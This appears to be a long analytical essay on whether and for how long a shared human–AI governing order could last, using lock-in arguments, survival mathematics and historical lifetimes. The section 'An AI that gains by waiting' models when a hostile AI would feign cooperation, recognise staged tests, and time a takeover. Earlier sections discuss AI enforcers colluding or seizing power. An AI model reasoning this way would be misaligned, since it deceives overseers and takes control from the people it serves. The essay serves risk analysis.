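The workshops looked for arrangements that people and AI systems would have no reason to leave. An arrangement could also last if AI systems stopped anyone from leaving. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI-run institutions could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By comparison, the longest-lived states in Ciliberti's database lasted around 2,000 years.

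The argument assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. It is about what well-resourced people could build if they wanted to, not how likely they are to build it.

### Values that do not drift

Judges who apply an old constitution often have to guess what its authors would have thought of a new case. An institution with AGI could instead store a mind that knows the authors' views in detail, and ask it. The philosopher William MacAskill compares this to a US Supreme Court that could consult the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

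Error correction would keep the stored record intact. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five 0.001% of the time. In an online discussion of the paper, Finnveden said that storing 25 bits for every bit would be a heavy burden for all of an institution's data, but a small one for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

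Even if the record is perfect, the AI systems acting on it have to learn about the world, and learning may change their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution restart an unchanged copy of the original system for each important decision. It could brief several copies in different ways and compare their conclusions. It could also reset its working systems often and use copies that have learned less to check the others.

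These methods work well against random drift but less well against an argument that changes every copy in the same way, since a majority vote would then confirm the error. A cautious enough institution could keep its systems away from such arguments, or even halt philosophy and technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably eliminate internal drift for practical purposes, but they can't rule out every source of it.

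### Copies and shared risks

Keeping copies of the AI systems and their equipment all over the world would protect the institution from local disasters. Global disasters are rare. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation, or about one such disaster every million years on average. The worst asteroid impacts and eruptions do most of their damage by blocking sunlight, and AI systems running on nuclear power could survive without it.

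*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) calculates how many copies are enough. If each copy has a chance μ of being destroyed in a given period, and the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all N in the same period is μ^N. For there to be some chance that the copies never all fail, the owner needs to increase N only in proportion to the logarithm of time. When μ is 10% a year, the owner needs slightly more than one extra copy each time the institution's age grows tenfold.

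In practice, Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger to be events that destroy all copies at once. If such an event has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the half-life is 693 years however many copies there are. Eubanks (2008) distinguishes surviving by being many from surviving by being smart, and argues that a civilisation must rely on being smart because there is only one of it. The same applies to an institution that governs the whole world.

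### What has ended governments before

Finnveden and colleagues list four causes that have ended governments: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies or social changes that favour new values, and internal rebellion.

AI would not by itself end foreign intervention. Hitler intended his Reich to last a thousand years, but it lasted 12 because Germany lost the Second World War. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign rivals, but creating one is a political task. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that it would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it.

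AI could remove ageing and death more completely than the other causes. An AI official need not age, and its copies protect it from accidents and assassins. An AI guard could also remain loyal to an office, whereas the mamluks' loyalty to al-Salih did not pass to his heir.

It is unclear how much longer this would make a regime last. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that dictators who did not age would stay in power only four years longer on average. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), points out that firms, cities and nations are also roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal.

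New technology would at first become a greater threat, because AI would speed up research and social change. If the wars and power shifts that end empires came ten times as often, Arbesman's 152-year half-life for empires would fall to about 15 years. The threat would disappear only when little was left to invent, or when one coalition was so dominant that no invention could help a rival overtake it.

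AI could also prevent many rebellions. A coup usually needs soldiers or officials to take part or stand aside, but a regime would not depend on them if loyal AI systems did its essential work. Rebels would then have to defeat the regime by force while it watched them. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent at least as much computing power as a human brain has. At that price, watching one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. If prices kept falling at past rates of between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, the yearly cost would drop to between $300 and $15,000 after ten years.

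In a mixed order, however, replacing human soldiers, officials and engineers with loyal AI systems would also remove much of the human side's leverage.

### Dominance and solved alignment

The longest estimates apply to an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance and can produce as many reliably aligned AI systems as it needs. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stopping all progress. They also think it could probably remain stable for a trillion years unless an alien civilisation interferes.

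A mixed order, in which people and AI systems governed the world together, could dominate everyone outside it, so no foreign power could overthrow it. But neither side could dominate the other, because the order would then no longer be mixed. The argument for extreme stability therefore doesn't cover the most obvious danger, which is that one side will take the other's share.

Solving alignment would make it safer for humans and AI to share power, but also less necessary. People who could make any AI system do what they wanted would share power with AI only by choice. Without that control, they might be unable to trust the AI that was supposed to enforce the arrangement.

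People might be able to build AI systems that enforce institutions even if they fail to align more capable systems, because enforcement requires only an easier version of alignment. According to Finnveden and colleagues, the enforcing systems would not need to be more capable than people, could be slow and expensive to test, and would only need values similar enough to those of their designers.

The enforcer would then have to restrain AI systems more capable than itself. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a dominant institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI, possibly by banning anything better. In this mixed order, AI systems far more capable than people already hold real power, so a ban would come too late unless those systems agreed to it.

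MacAskill describes how a treaty could be enforced without a single ruler. Two countries could agree to build all their military and police AI systems to uphold the treaty, and to inspect each other's systems. People and AI systems could in principle do the same while both still had leverage, so that an AI that later became stronger could not break its promise. But people would have to understand the inner workings of AI systems well enough to detect a hidden exception. The AI side would probably find its half of the inspection much easier.

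### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution need not be very stable at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". So the point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

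Whether such an order eventually fails depends on how the risk changes from one period to the next. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last and always carries a 10% risk of failure. The chance of surviving every period is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × … = 0

If the risk also halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the product is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.813

| Periods completed | Year | Still standing if risk stays at 10% | Still standing if risk halves |
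|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 30 | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 70 | 72.9% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 150 | 65.6% | 82.3% |
| 5 | 310 | 59.0% | 81.8% |
| 6 | 630 | 53.1% | 81.6% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 47.8% | 81.4% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 16.7% | 81.3% |

With a constant 10% risk of ending in each period, an arrangement's median life is about 950 years, as read from a smooth curve through these points. The median would be only 66 years if every period lasted ten years. Every arrangement of this kind eventually ends, but the mean life is infinite because the periods lengthen faster than the number of surviving arrangements falls.

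If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves each period, about 81% of orders never fail, so those orders would not be transient. Sandberg and Armstrong use the rule that indefinite survival is possible if the risks of all the periods add up to a finite total. Here they add up to 20%, whereas a constant 10% risk would add up to infinity.

Under Kramers' formula, the barrier has to rise by 0.69 times the noise strength in each period to keep the risk at 10%, and by twice that amount to halve the risk from one period to the next. If the barrier rises by a fixed amount greater than 0.69 times the noise strength in each period, the arrangement has some chance of lasting forever. Because each period is twice as long as the last, the barrier can rise more and more slowly in calendar time.

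More than three-quarters of the failures in the halving case happen within the first 30 years. If the first period carried a 30% risk instead of 10%, only 51% of orders would last forever. If there were also a constant risk of 0.01% a year that nobody could reduce, every order would eventually fail, and even those that avoided all other dangers would have a half-life of about 6,900 years.

Rulers have often used their time in office to try to extend it, but some evidence suggests that this rarely made them more secure over time. Haywood reports research on Chinese emperors which found that a long reign did not make the next year any safer. For escape velocity to be realistic, AI must therefore give rulers ways to entrench themselves that the emperors lacked.

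The same technology could also shorten the life of a mixed order if nobody had used it to secure that order. Finnveden and colleagues note that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a highly stable state, it will eventually enter one. If a group had a 1% chance each year of gaining sole power, a mixed order would have a half-life of 69 years, even if nothing else threatened it.

### Why later periods might be safer

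MacAskill describes several developments that could reduce the risk over time. Leaders who didn't age could stay in power themselves. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind and staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Leaders could also design AI successors who shared their values, or choose to make their own beliefs permanent. If most of the population were AI systems designed to support the regime, it would need little surveillance.

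AI systems could help preserve an arrangement in which they share power with humans if they were built to value sharing power and to build their successors the same way. But whoever designed them could change the design. People who modified their own beliefs might also come to accept less power than they would now consider tolerable.

Other developments would reduce disruptions. Advanced AI could predict floods, epidemics and political mistakes, and new inventions would become rarer as society approached technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered nearly everything it ever will. A global concentration of power would remove competition between countries, but it would end a mixed order unless the people and AI systems inside it remained independent of each other.

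A mixed order might benefit most from what MacAskill calls indefinite defence-dominance, in which holding territory is always much easier than conquering it. Several powers could then keep what they had without any of them ruling the others. MacAskill thinks this might happen if different groups settled different star systems. On Earth, defence-dominance has always been temporary, because attackers eventually found ways to breach castles and trenches. AI systems could also undermine a defensive position from within, for example by hacking it.

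A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's paper, objected that several long-lived AI institutions with conflicting values might fight and evolve instead of settling down. If defence were easier than attack, that would prevent much of the fighting, but the institutions could still compete for trade, talent or supporters. Each one might last a very long time while the balance between them kept shifting.

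### Pauses and constitutions that expire

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, also gives a hopeful version of escape velocity. "Viatopia" is his term for a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The country leading in AI might pause frontier development for one month, and by the end its leaders might see that they needed another month, and later several more. It could also invite representatives from every country to spend a month writing a constitution for the world after AGI. If the representatives needed more time, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate.

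A one-month pause is easier to agree on than one lasting decades, but a pause that needs repeated renewal can be fragile. For a pause renewed every month to have an even chance of lasting ten years, each of the 119 renewals would need a 99.4% chance of success. If each extension were twice as long as the period before it, six renewals would be enough, and each would need an 89% chance of success.

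Two readers of MacAskill's essay raised objections. Jacob Watts noted that the story about entrenched rulers assumes their motives stay the same, whereas people who are deliberating may change their minds and might not want to keep extending the pause. Watts also pointed out that conventions whose decisions last for longer and longer periods could themselves become a gradual form of lock-in. Doubling the length of each extension makes this worse, because it leaves fewer occasions to stop. OscarD warned that people who want faster AI development might oppose even a short pause if they expected it to become a very long one.

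An expiry date makes it harder for a temporary arrangement to become permanent by default. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless legislators reauthorise them. Since AI could compress decades of change into far less time, a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, the same as the half-life Elkins and colleagues found for actual constitutions.

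MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But people might become steadily less useful to AI systems while they wait to renegotiate, which did not happen to those countries in Intelsat. In the fast case of Mohseni's model, no bargain benefits both sides after year 9, so a constitution that expired in year 20 would force people to renegotiate with little to offer.

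One argument for making some commitments early is that some deals benefit both parties only while neither knows how the future will turn out, according to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes safeguards for such deals, including limits on how much of their future resources people can stake and ways to void agreements that were clearly misconceived from the start. Any power to void agreements would also need rules about who could use it, especially if one side had become much stronger.

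Hanson objects to protecting a long period of reflection. A central power strong enough to limit competition while people deliberate could also prevent change permanently, so he thinks it might cause the lock-in it was meant to avoid. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which society must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

### Who controls the enforcer

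Someone must decide what an AI-enforced constitution means and whether to change it. MacAskill expects the most obvious design to give the final say on both to the governing board of the project that built the AI. The board could then undo any division of power between people and AI systems that the constitution set out. If the enforcing AI made these decisions itself, it could do the same. Human enforcers have gained power over the institutions they served, as when al-Mu'tasim's Turkish guards began choosing caliphs within 20 years of his death.

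Dividing enforcement could reduce this danger. MacAskill suggests buying military AI from several providers and having several branches of government oversee it. He also suggests giving other democracies a stronger role in making advanced chips, so that the leading country can't act alone.

Suppose there are three enforcers, any two of which can overrule the third. Each has a 1% chance per year of falling under someone's control, and the others restore it by the end of the year if they can. The chance of losing at least two in the same year is 0.03%, which gives the arrangement a half-life of about 2,300 years, compared with 69 years for a single enforcer. If the three share a flaw that gives someone a 0.5% chance per year of taking over all of them, the half-life falls to about 130 years. Even without an outside attack, two enforcers could agree to divide power between themselves. Separate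 enforcers therefore help only if they are built differently and people can detect a deal between them.

People could keep control of something the enforcers need, such as electricity, but the institution would then be less durable than the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, which lasts partly because it doesn't need anyone's cooperation. A future government could end the arrangement by cutting off the supply.

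Without such a switch, people might still be able to vote on important decisions for thousands of years. Their power would be real as long as the enforcers carried out the results, but if the enforcers stopped, people could not force them to start again.

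## Whether past lifetimes predict future ones

AI has never enforced a constitution, so estimates of how long such a constitution could last rest on argument alone. We have records of how long empires, written constitutions and figurehead rulers lasted, but none of those orders included AI. To forecast how long a mixed order of humans and AI would last, we have to apply those records to a new kind of order or extrapolate from the order's own history, which would at first cover only a few years.

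### Calendar years and technological change

An order with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, close to the rate for Arbesman's empires, has a 69% chance of lasting 75 years. But if new weapons, industries and ideas usually end such orders, the hazard rate may rise in proportion to the pace of technological change. If so, technological change ten times as fast would raise the hazard rate to 5% a year and reduce the chance of lasting 75 years to 2.4%.

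MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress, at recent rates, in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because companies run models about ten times more efficiently each year on 2.5 times as much computing power. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow nearly as fast as AI research effort. Allowing for diminishing returns, they calculate that research effort would need to rise about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort rises ten-million-fold.

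Clinical trials, laboratory equipment and factories can't speed up this much. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these limits will slow some fields, but expect fast progress in others, such as mathematics and computer science, to keep the average high. That average is a poor guide to political risk, however, because making a century's progress in mathematics within a few years need not bring as many coups as a normal century would. Legislatures, elections and people's habits would still largely move at their old pace.

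In the table, only part of the 0.5% hazard rate is assumed to speed up with technology. The table also shows what happens if the fast pace lasts ten years and then returns to normal.

| Share of the hazard that speeds up tenfold | Chance of lasting 75 years if the fast pace continues | Chance if it lasts only ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.4% | 44% |
| Half | 13% | 55% |
| A tenth | 49% | 66% |
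| None | 69% | 69% |

The 2.4% figure therefore holds only if 750 years of progress happen in 75 years, far more than MacAskill and Moorhouse claim. An arrangement that survived one very fast decade could still last a long time.

People need time to respond to shocks, so slow institutions don't always make an order safer. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that at ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

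Kramers' formula shows how much this mismatch could matter. If shocks and repairs both happened twice as fast, an order would last half as long. If shocks came twice as often but people repaired the damage at the old pace, the noise strength would double. A barrier that had been seven times the noise strength would then be only 3.5 times as large, and the order's expected lifetime would shrink by a factor of about 33.

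### Gott's rule

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old. He had no reason to think he was visiting at a special time, so he assumed that his visit was equally likely to come at any point in the Wall's lifetime. This gave a 50% chance that it came in the middle half, which meant that the Wall would last between 2.7 and 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years later, within that range.

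The same assumption gives a general rule. The chance that something will last at least Y times its present age again is

1/(1 + Y)

With 95% probability, the remaining life of a mixed order of humans and AI is between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times that age. An order aged 4 years would have between about 0.1 and 156 years left, with a 20% chance of ending within a year and a 5% chance of lasting at least another 75 years. These figures depend on the date chosen for its start. If AI systems were judged to have held real power for only one year, the upper limit would fall from 156 years to 39.

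Gott tested the rule on 44 plays running in and around Broadway in 1993. The philosopher Toby Ord reports in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that all 42 plays that had closed by 2016 did so within their 95% intervals. Of the 313 world leaders in power in 1993, 94% left office within theirs.

In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves objects that these tests don't support predictions about a particular thing whose age we know. About half the members of any large sample chosen without regard to age will be in the first half of their lives, but this doesn't give a 60-year-old an even chance of reaching 120. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that were over ten years old. He gave Gott two-to-one odds that the dog would live to twice its age. Gott refused. By 2008 all six dogs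 had died without reaching twice their 1999 ages.

In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland answer that Gott meant his rule only for cases where we have no other information about how long something will last. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two erupting, one that started a few minutes ago and one that has been going for years. Most people would be more surprised to see the second one stop just then. The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks we should collect data instead of guessing. Monton and Kierland reply that data can be hard to get, and that we may need a forecast in the meantime.

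Gott endorsed a derivation of his rule that starts by giving each possible total lifetime T a weight of 1/T, so that a lifetime of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100. It then divides by T again, because a longer life has more moments when we might have come across the thing, which makes any particular age less likely. Gott's rule follows from the resulting weight of 1/T². Caves calls the derivation a mistake, because we are also more likely to find long-lived things still in progress, and that cancels the second division. Without that division, the weights for long lifetimes add up to infinity, so they give no forecast. To get Gott's rule, we would have to start with 1/T², which favours short lives more strongly than 1/T does.

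Despite this dispute, both papers limit the rule to cases where we know almost nothing. We do know something about the time scales of a mixed order. These include how long an AI's dependence on people takes to halve, how long it would take to build chip factories that robots could run, and how often governments change. Nobody has measured the first, but even a rough estimate would be more relevant than the order's age.

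### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have a longer expected remaining life the longer they have already lasted. For example, a book that has been in print for 300 years will probably outlast one that appeared three years ago. In a narrower form of the effect, which matches Gott's rule, the median remaining life equals the present age.

If an order has a known, constant hazard rate, its age does not affect how much longer it is likely to last, so there is no Lindy effect. Ord shows that the effect returns if the rate is constant but unknown. Suppose a mixed order is equally likely to have a hazard rate of 10% or 1% a year. At the start, its chance of lasting 75 years is 24%. After 4 years, its chance of lasting another 75 is 28%, and after 20 years it is 41%. The hazard rate has not changed, but each year the order survives makes it more likely that the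 rate is 1%.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a similar rule, which starts by treating every possible chance of failure as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the chance of failure on the next one is 1/(n + 2). For a mixed order that has lasted 4 years, that is 17% for the coming year, close to the 20% from Gott's rule. Both figures are high because the record is so short.

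Ord also describes a version in which an order's robustness rises and falls at random. The order ends when its robustness drops below some minimum, and its median remaining life is three times its present age. This could describe a mixed order in which each side sometimes gained and sometimes lost leverage, with no overall trend.

The effect can persist even if the hazard rate rises over time, because an order that has lasted a long time is more likely to be one whose risk started very low. But it disappears if the rate grows exponentially, as it does for adult humans, and it fades if we are sure that the rate is above some minimum. If AI systems' growing independence doubled the risk every ten years, as in the earlier example, a mixed order's survival would eventually stop being a reason to expect a longer future. So whether the effect applies to a mixed order depends on how fast drift raises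 the hazard rate, which we would have to measure separately.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, which is a well-known case of a dangerous arrangement that has lasted. Japan is still the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack in war (The Straits Times, *Hiroshima urges leaders to abolish nuclear weapons on 81st A-bomb anniversary*, 2026).

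If the hazard rate h is constant, the chance of no such war in 81 years is e^(−81h). This is 5% when h is 3.7% a year, so the record rules out higher rates at the 95% confidence level. Counting from 1949, when the Soviet Union's first test made it the second nuclear power, raises the limit to 3.9%.

*Time to nuclear Armageddon* lists earlier estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war, which range from one in a million to 7%. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* puts that risk at 0.38% a year. Rethink Priorities estimates the yearly risk of any nuclear war at 1.1%.

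| Constant hazard rate per year | Chance of 81 years without war | Chance of another 75 years without war |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 6% |
| 1.1% | 41% | 44% |
| 0.38% | 74% | 75% |

The record is strong evidence against a steady annual risk of 7%, but it is little help in distinguishing 1.1% from 0.38%. Eight decades are too short to settle this, so a few quiet years would be very weak evidence about the stability of a mixed order. By the same formula, four years without a collapse rule out only hazard rates above 75% a year.

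The nuclear risk has probably not been constant either. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) considers 0.38% too high for the period since the Cold War, because governments have learned from close calls and have new ways to de-escalate. But *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collected forecasts of imminent nuclear war in the autumn of 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, and these ranged from 1.6% to 17%. Strictly, the 81 years limit only the sum of the yearly risks, so most of the danger may have come in a few crises, and the next could be worse.

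Long quiet periods also occur by chance. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated wars at a constant rate, based on data for 1823–2003. Most simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one that followed the Second World War. The same model gives a 43% chance per century of a war as deadly as that one. At this rate, an 81-year period has about a 63% chance of passing without such a war.

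Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that we can't infer from Earth's survival that catastrophes leaving no survivors are rare, because observers exist only in places that have survived. They avoid this problem by using the ages of planets and the relatively late formation of Earth, and conclude that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. The problem is smaller for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors, but it would apply fully to a mixed order that could end only in human extinction. For such an order, near misses and smaller failures would be better evidence than survival, because people would be alive to count them.

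### An AI that gains by waiting

Unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI might choose when to act. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that if an AI wanted power that people would refuse it, showing this while they could still shut it down would defeat its purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system's later change of behaviour a "treacherous turn". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, thinks a hostile AI might spend decades building trust and making people depend on it for energy, finance and security.

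If this is right, calm is weak evidence of safety. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that an AI is hostile. If a hostile AI had a 10% chance of acting each year, 30 quiet years would lower our estimate to 1%. If it would act only once people could no longer stop it, and there was a 10% chance of reaching that point within 30 years, the same quiet years would lower our estimate only to 18%. The calm could even increase the danger by encouraging people to hand over more control.

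An AI has reason to delay a takeover only if its prospects will improve. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns one unit of reward per step and that people may shut down at any step. Taking over always succeeds and removes the threat of shutdown, but it carries a fixed penalty. Conditions never change in this model, so the AI either takes over at once or never does. Suppose it values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step. It then expects about 50 units from cooperating and 99 from taking over, before the penalty, so it takes over if the penalty is below about 49. If it values each step's reward at only 90% of the previous step's, it would not take over even with no penalty. If conditions never changed, a first year without a takeover attempt would be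 excellent evidence of safety. In an arrangement between humans and AI where conditions do change, the AI's chance of success might rise every year, which would give it a reason to wait.

But waiting is also risky for the AI. Developers may retrain it, which could change its goals, or replace it with another model. Suppose that it would succeed today with probability q, that it has a chance d each year of losing its opportunity, and that it cares only about eventual success. It should not plan to wait longer than

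ln(1/q) / −ln(1 − d)

years, because beyond that point even certain success would not make up for the risk of losing its opportunity first.

| Yearly chance of losing the opportunity | Longest wait if success today is 5% likely | Longest wait if success today is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 28 years | 7 years |
| 1% | 298 years | 69 years |

An AI that expected developers to replace it soon would therefore have little reason to stay quiet for decades. It might make an early attempt that people could defeat, which would at least warn them. But it might wait longer if it expected its successors to share its goals, if it benefited from cooperating in the meantime, or if a failed attempt would leave it worse off than never trying.

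Other AI systems could also make waiting less attractive. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", legal entities through which AI agents would hold resources that courts could see and confiscate. It argues that AI agents that profit from trade would have their own reasons to stop a rogue. They would not stop it if they shared its goals or expected to gain from its success.

Researchers disagree about how likely such a patient, hostile AI is. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it could arise if training rewarded the wrong behaviour, the system carried the wrong goal into new situations, and it became capable enough to plan around its developers. The paper calls this path "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the system and its use. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, many takeover plans would probably require considerable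 patience. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes simple simulations designed to reward a treacherous turn. No such turn arose from ordinary training, although researchers could easily plant one.

A calm period would be more reassuring if AI systems had passed up good opportunities to take power during it. Developers could stage such opportunities, but a capable system might recognise the test and behave well for that reason. Calm across many systems with different training would also be stronger evidence than calm from one, because some hostile systems would probably be less patient than others. The agents that broke their limits in 2026 did so while developers could still stop them, which suggests that not every system waits for a safe moment, but we can't tell from this what a more capable system would do. We would have stronger evidence if we could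 read a system's internal workings well enough to find a hidden plan or show that there was none.

### Choosing a comparison

The forecast for a mixed order also depends heavily on which past orders we compare it with. The table uses the lifetimes from earlier sections to calculate the chances of lasting 75 years, assuming constant hazard rates.

| Comparison | Typical lifetime | Chance of lasting 75 years |
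|---|---|---|
| Arbesman's empires | mean of 220 years | 71% |
| Written constitutions | half-life of 19 years | 6% |
| Regimes between democracy and autocracy | mean of 5 years | practically none |

Another set of past civilisations has a mean lifetime of 336 years, which would give 80%, though *Contact Inequality* (2020) describes the set as neither representative nor unbiased. Much of the spread comes from different definitions of an end. An empire can survive a dozen changes of constitution, and a mixed order could similarly survive many changes in how people and AI systems divide tasks.

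How long a mixed order has already lasted could help us choose between these comparisons. If we initially thought it equally likely to have the hazard rate of empires or that of regimes between democracy and autocracy, its surviving ten years would move the odds to about seven to one in favour of the empires' rate. This assumes that hazard rates are constant and that neither side is waiting for a better moment to act.

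The structure of a mixed order looks most like that of regimes between democracy and autocracy, where two groups also share power. As with the caliphs and their guards, the stronger side may still need something only the weaker side can supply. Like a constitution, a mixed order is partly a convention. If it spanned several countries, it would also face wars and rivals, as empires did.

None of the historical samples includes a party that could copy itself, or thousands of officials who might all make the same mistake on the same day. Past rulers and soldiers aged at the same rate as their opponents, and no army could double its abilities within a few months. When the orders in these samples ended, people were still in charge of what came next and could replace a failed order with a better one, which they could not do if a mixed order ended in permanent AI control.

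The largest difference from past orders is in how much the stronger side depends on people. Historical records can show how long orders lasted while the stronger side needed human labour, but they contain no case in which it stopped needing people altogether.
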